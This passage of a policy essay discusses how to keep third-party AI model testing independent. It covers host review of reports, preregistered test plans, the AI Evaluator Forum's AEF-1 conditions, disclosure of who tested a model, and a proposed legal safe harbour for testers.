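Brundage and colleagues would let the host correct factual errors and add missing evidence at fixed points. The final record would include the host's objections and the auditor's answers. The company's board would get the full report, and the public would get a summary that the auditor confirms is fair. This is a good compromise because it keeps dangerous details private without letting the host write the summary alone.

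OpenAI published some of its confidentiality and publication terms for outside testers in November 2025. According to a summary by Stan Ventures, OpenAI reviews drafts only to keep proprietary or risky information from getting out, and payment never depends on whether the results are favourable. These terms are sensible, but "risky information" could cover a lot. If a company claims that an embarrassing flaw is too dangerous to describe, a referee should decide whether that is true. A deadline for the review would also help, because a long delay can do almost as much damage as a ban.

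In the softening model, publication makes a softened report more likely to be exposed, because more people can check the findings. But a harsh public report also hurts the host more than a private one, so the host has more reason not to invite the tester again. Publication rights therefore work best alongside a guarantee of future access.

Testers can protect themselves by giving a referee, before they start, a plan that lists the tests they will run and what will count as a failure. A missing result is then easy to notice, even if the report stays private. Improvised attacks can't go into the plan, but the testers can log each one as they try it.

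In December 2025 a group of testing organisations, the AI Evaluator Forum, launched a set of minimum conditions for independent tests, called AEF-1. Brundage and colleagues and Charnock and colleagues describe several of its requirements:

| AEF-1 requirement | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|
| Payment must not depend on the results | The host can still hire someone gentler next time |
| Testers disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence | Disclosing a conflict doesn't remove it |
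| Testers choose their own methods and measures | Their choices are limited by the time and access they get |
| Testers get enough technical access for the property they are testing | Someone has to decide how much is enough |

The freedom to choose methods may be the most valuable of these, because a host that picks the tests can get a favorable result even from an honest tester. Developers can offer useful advice. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), for instance, recommends ways to design valid tests. But testers should be free to ignore such advice if they disclose that they did.

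Some companies still don't disclose who tested their models. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI named the British and American institutes and three private organisations, while another company preferred to keep its testers' identities private. Readers can't look for a conflict of interest if they don't know who did the work. They also need to know a test's purpose and which uses of the model it covers, which Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends disclosing. A good result on a customer service test, for example, is no evidence about hacking.

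### Legal protection for testers

If a tester's report caused a developer's share price to fall, the developer could sue. Even a weak case could ruin a small organisation, so the tester might turn down the riskiest models or describe their flaws more gently. A company can also close the accounts of researchers who test its public models without an invitation, because its terms of service may forbid the attacks they need to try.

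Brundage and colleagues propose a safe harbour, a rule that would protect testers from legal claims if they act in good faith, follow disclosed rules, report flaws responsibly and avoid misusing sensitive information. It would also protect them from having their accounts closed. Developers could offer much of this now by promising in their terms not to retaliate, as many companies already do for people who report ordinary security flaws.

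The safe harbour should not cover careless testing. If it covered mistakes like Irregular's open internet connection, the victim could have nobody to sue. It makes more sense to protect what testers publish in good faith but leave them responsible for damage their tests do to outsiders.

Even with a promise not to sue, a tester may fear that the developer won't invite it back. A contract covering the developer's next several models would do more to remove that fear, provided that the developer can end the contract only for a stated breach and a referee decides whether one has occurred.
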